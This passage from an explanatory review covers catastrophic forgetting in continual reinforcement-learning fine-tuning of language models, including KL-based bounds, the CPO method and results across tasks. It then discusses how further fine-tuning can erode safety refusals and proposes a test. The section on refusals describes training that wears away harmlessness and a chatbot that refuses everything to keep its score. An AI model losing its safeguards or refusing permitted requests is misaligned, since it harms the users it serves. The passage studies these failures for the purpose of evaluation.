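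Luo and colleagues blame where the KL penalty applies. GRPO measures it on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on how answers to old prompts change. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D̄ is the average KL divergence per token on old prompts. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of 100 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the divergence has to be ten times smaller.

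Their method, continual policy optimisation (CPO), needs neither old prompts nor old rewards. After each task, it adds the weights that changed most to a protected list, and it penalises later training in proportion to how much those weights change. Penalising the square of the change gave a much lower final accuracy, 57.4, because many small changes add little to a squared penalty. Protecting random weights gave 56.2, barely better than GSPO alone.

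This doesn't fully contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained on one task and then tested general abilities. Luo and colleagues trained on five dissimilar tasks in a row, where a shift measured on financial charts may reveal little about navigation. Dissimilarity also mattered in Chen and colleagues' simulations, where reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new target was far from anything the model already produced. The company can expect less damage from reinforcement learning than from carelessly tuned SFT, but how much less will depend on how far training on coding changes the chatbot's old behaviour.

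### What happens to refusals

These studies provide little direct evidence about harmlessness. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their tests of old abilities, one with prompts designed to trick a chatbot and one with openly harmful requests. They chose these because earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. But the main results average both tests with mathematics and other skills.

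An average can hide the failure the company fears. Joshi and colleagues used the same two tests in a set of nine, and one of their selection rules accepts an average loss of up to 2 points. That rule would accept an 18-point drop in refusals of harmful requests if the other eight scores stayed the same, because the average would fall by exactly 2.

In their breakdown by type of test, most of the loss came from tests where the model has to write an answer, including both safety tests. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests held up fairly well. This resembles Nijjer's agent, whose reward head still worked after its actor had got worse. A chatbot might still recognise harmful answers after it has stopped avoiding them, and that ability could then be used to re-teach it. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats to separate lost knowledge from knowledge that the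 model no longer uses.

No experiment in this section trains a chatbot on a new objective while a reward model keeps scoring an old objective that people no longer rate. CPPO comes closest, but people had just rated the kind of posts its model was trained on. COPR and the methods of Huang, Marek and their colleagues replay stored or generated text, and CPO restricts updates. The other studies mostly compare ordinary training methods.

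The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains why the gap could soon matter more. Developers can now do safety training last and then freeze the model, which gives that training a "last-mover advantage". Safety training would lose this advantage in a chatbot that keeps learning after deployment. The essay proposes a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment, which is a form of rehearsal, but it doesn't test the idea.

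Like the robot's engineers, the company could run the missing test before its raters leave. It would train one copy of the chatbot on code alone, a second on code and difficult prompts scored by a frozen reward model, and a third on code and stored refusals. The raters could then compare the three on new requests. Some of these should be harmless, to catch a chatbot that has kept its score by refusing everything.
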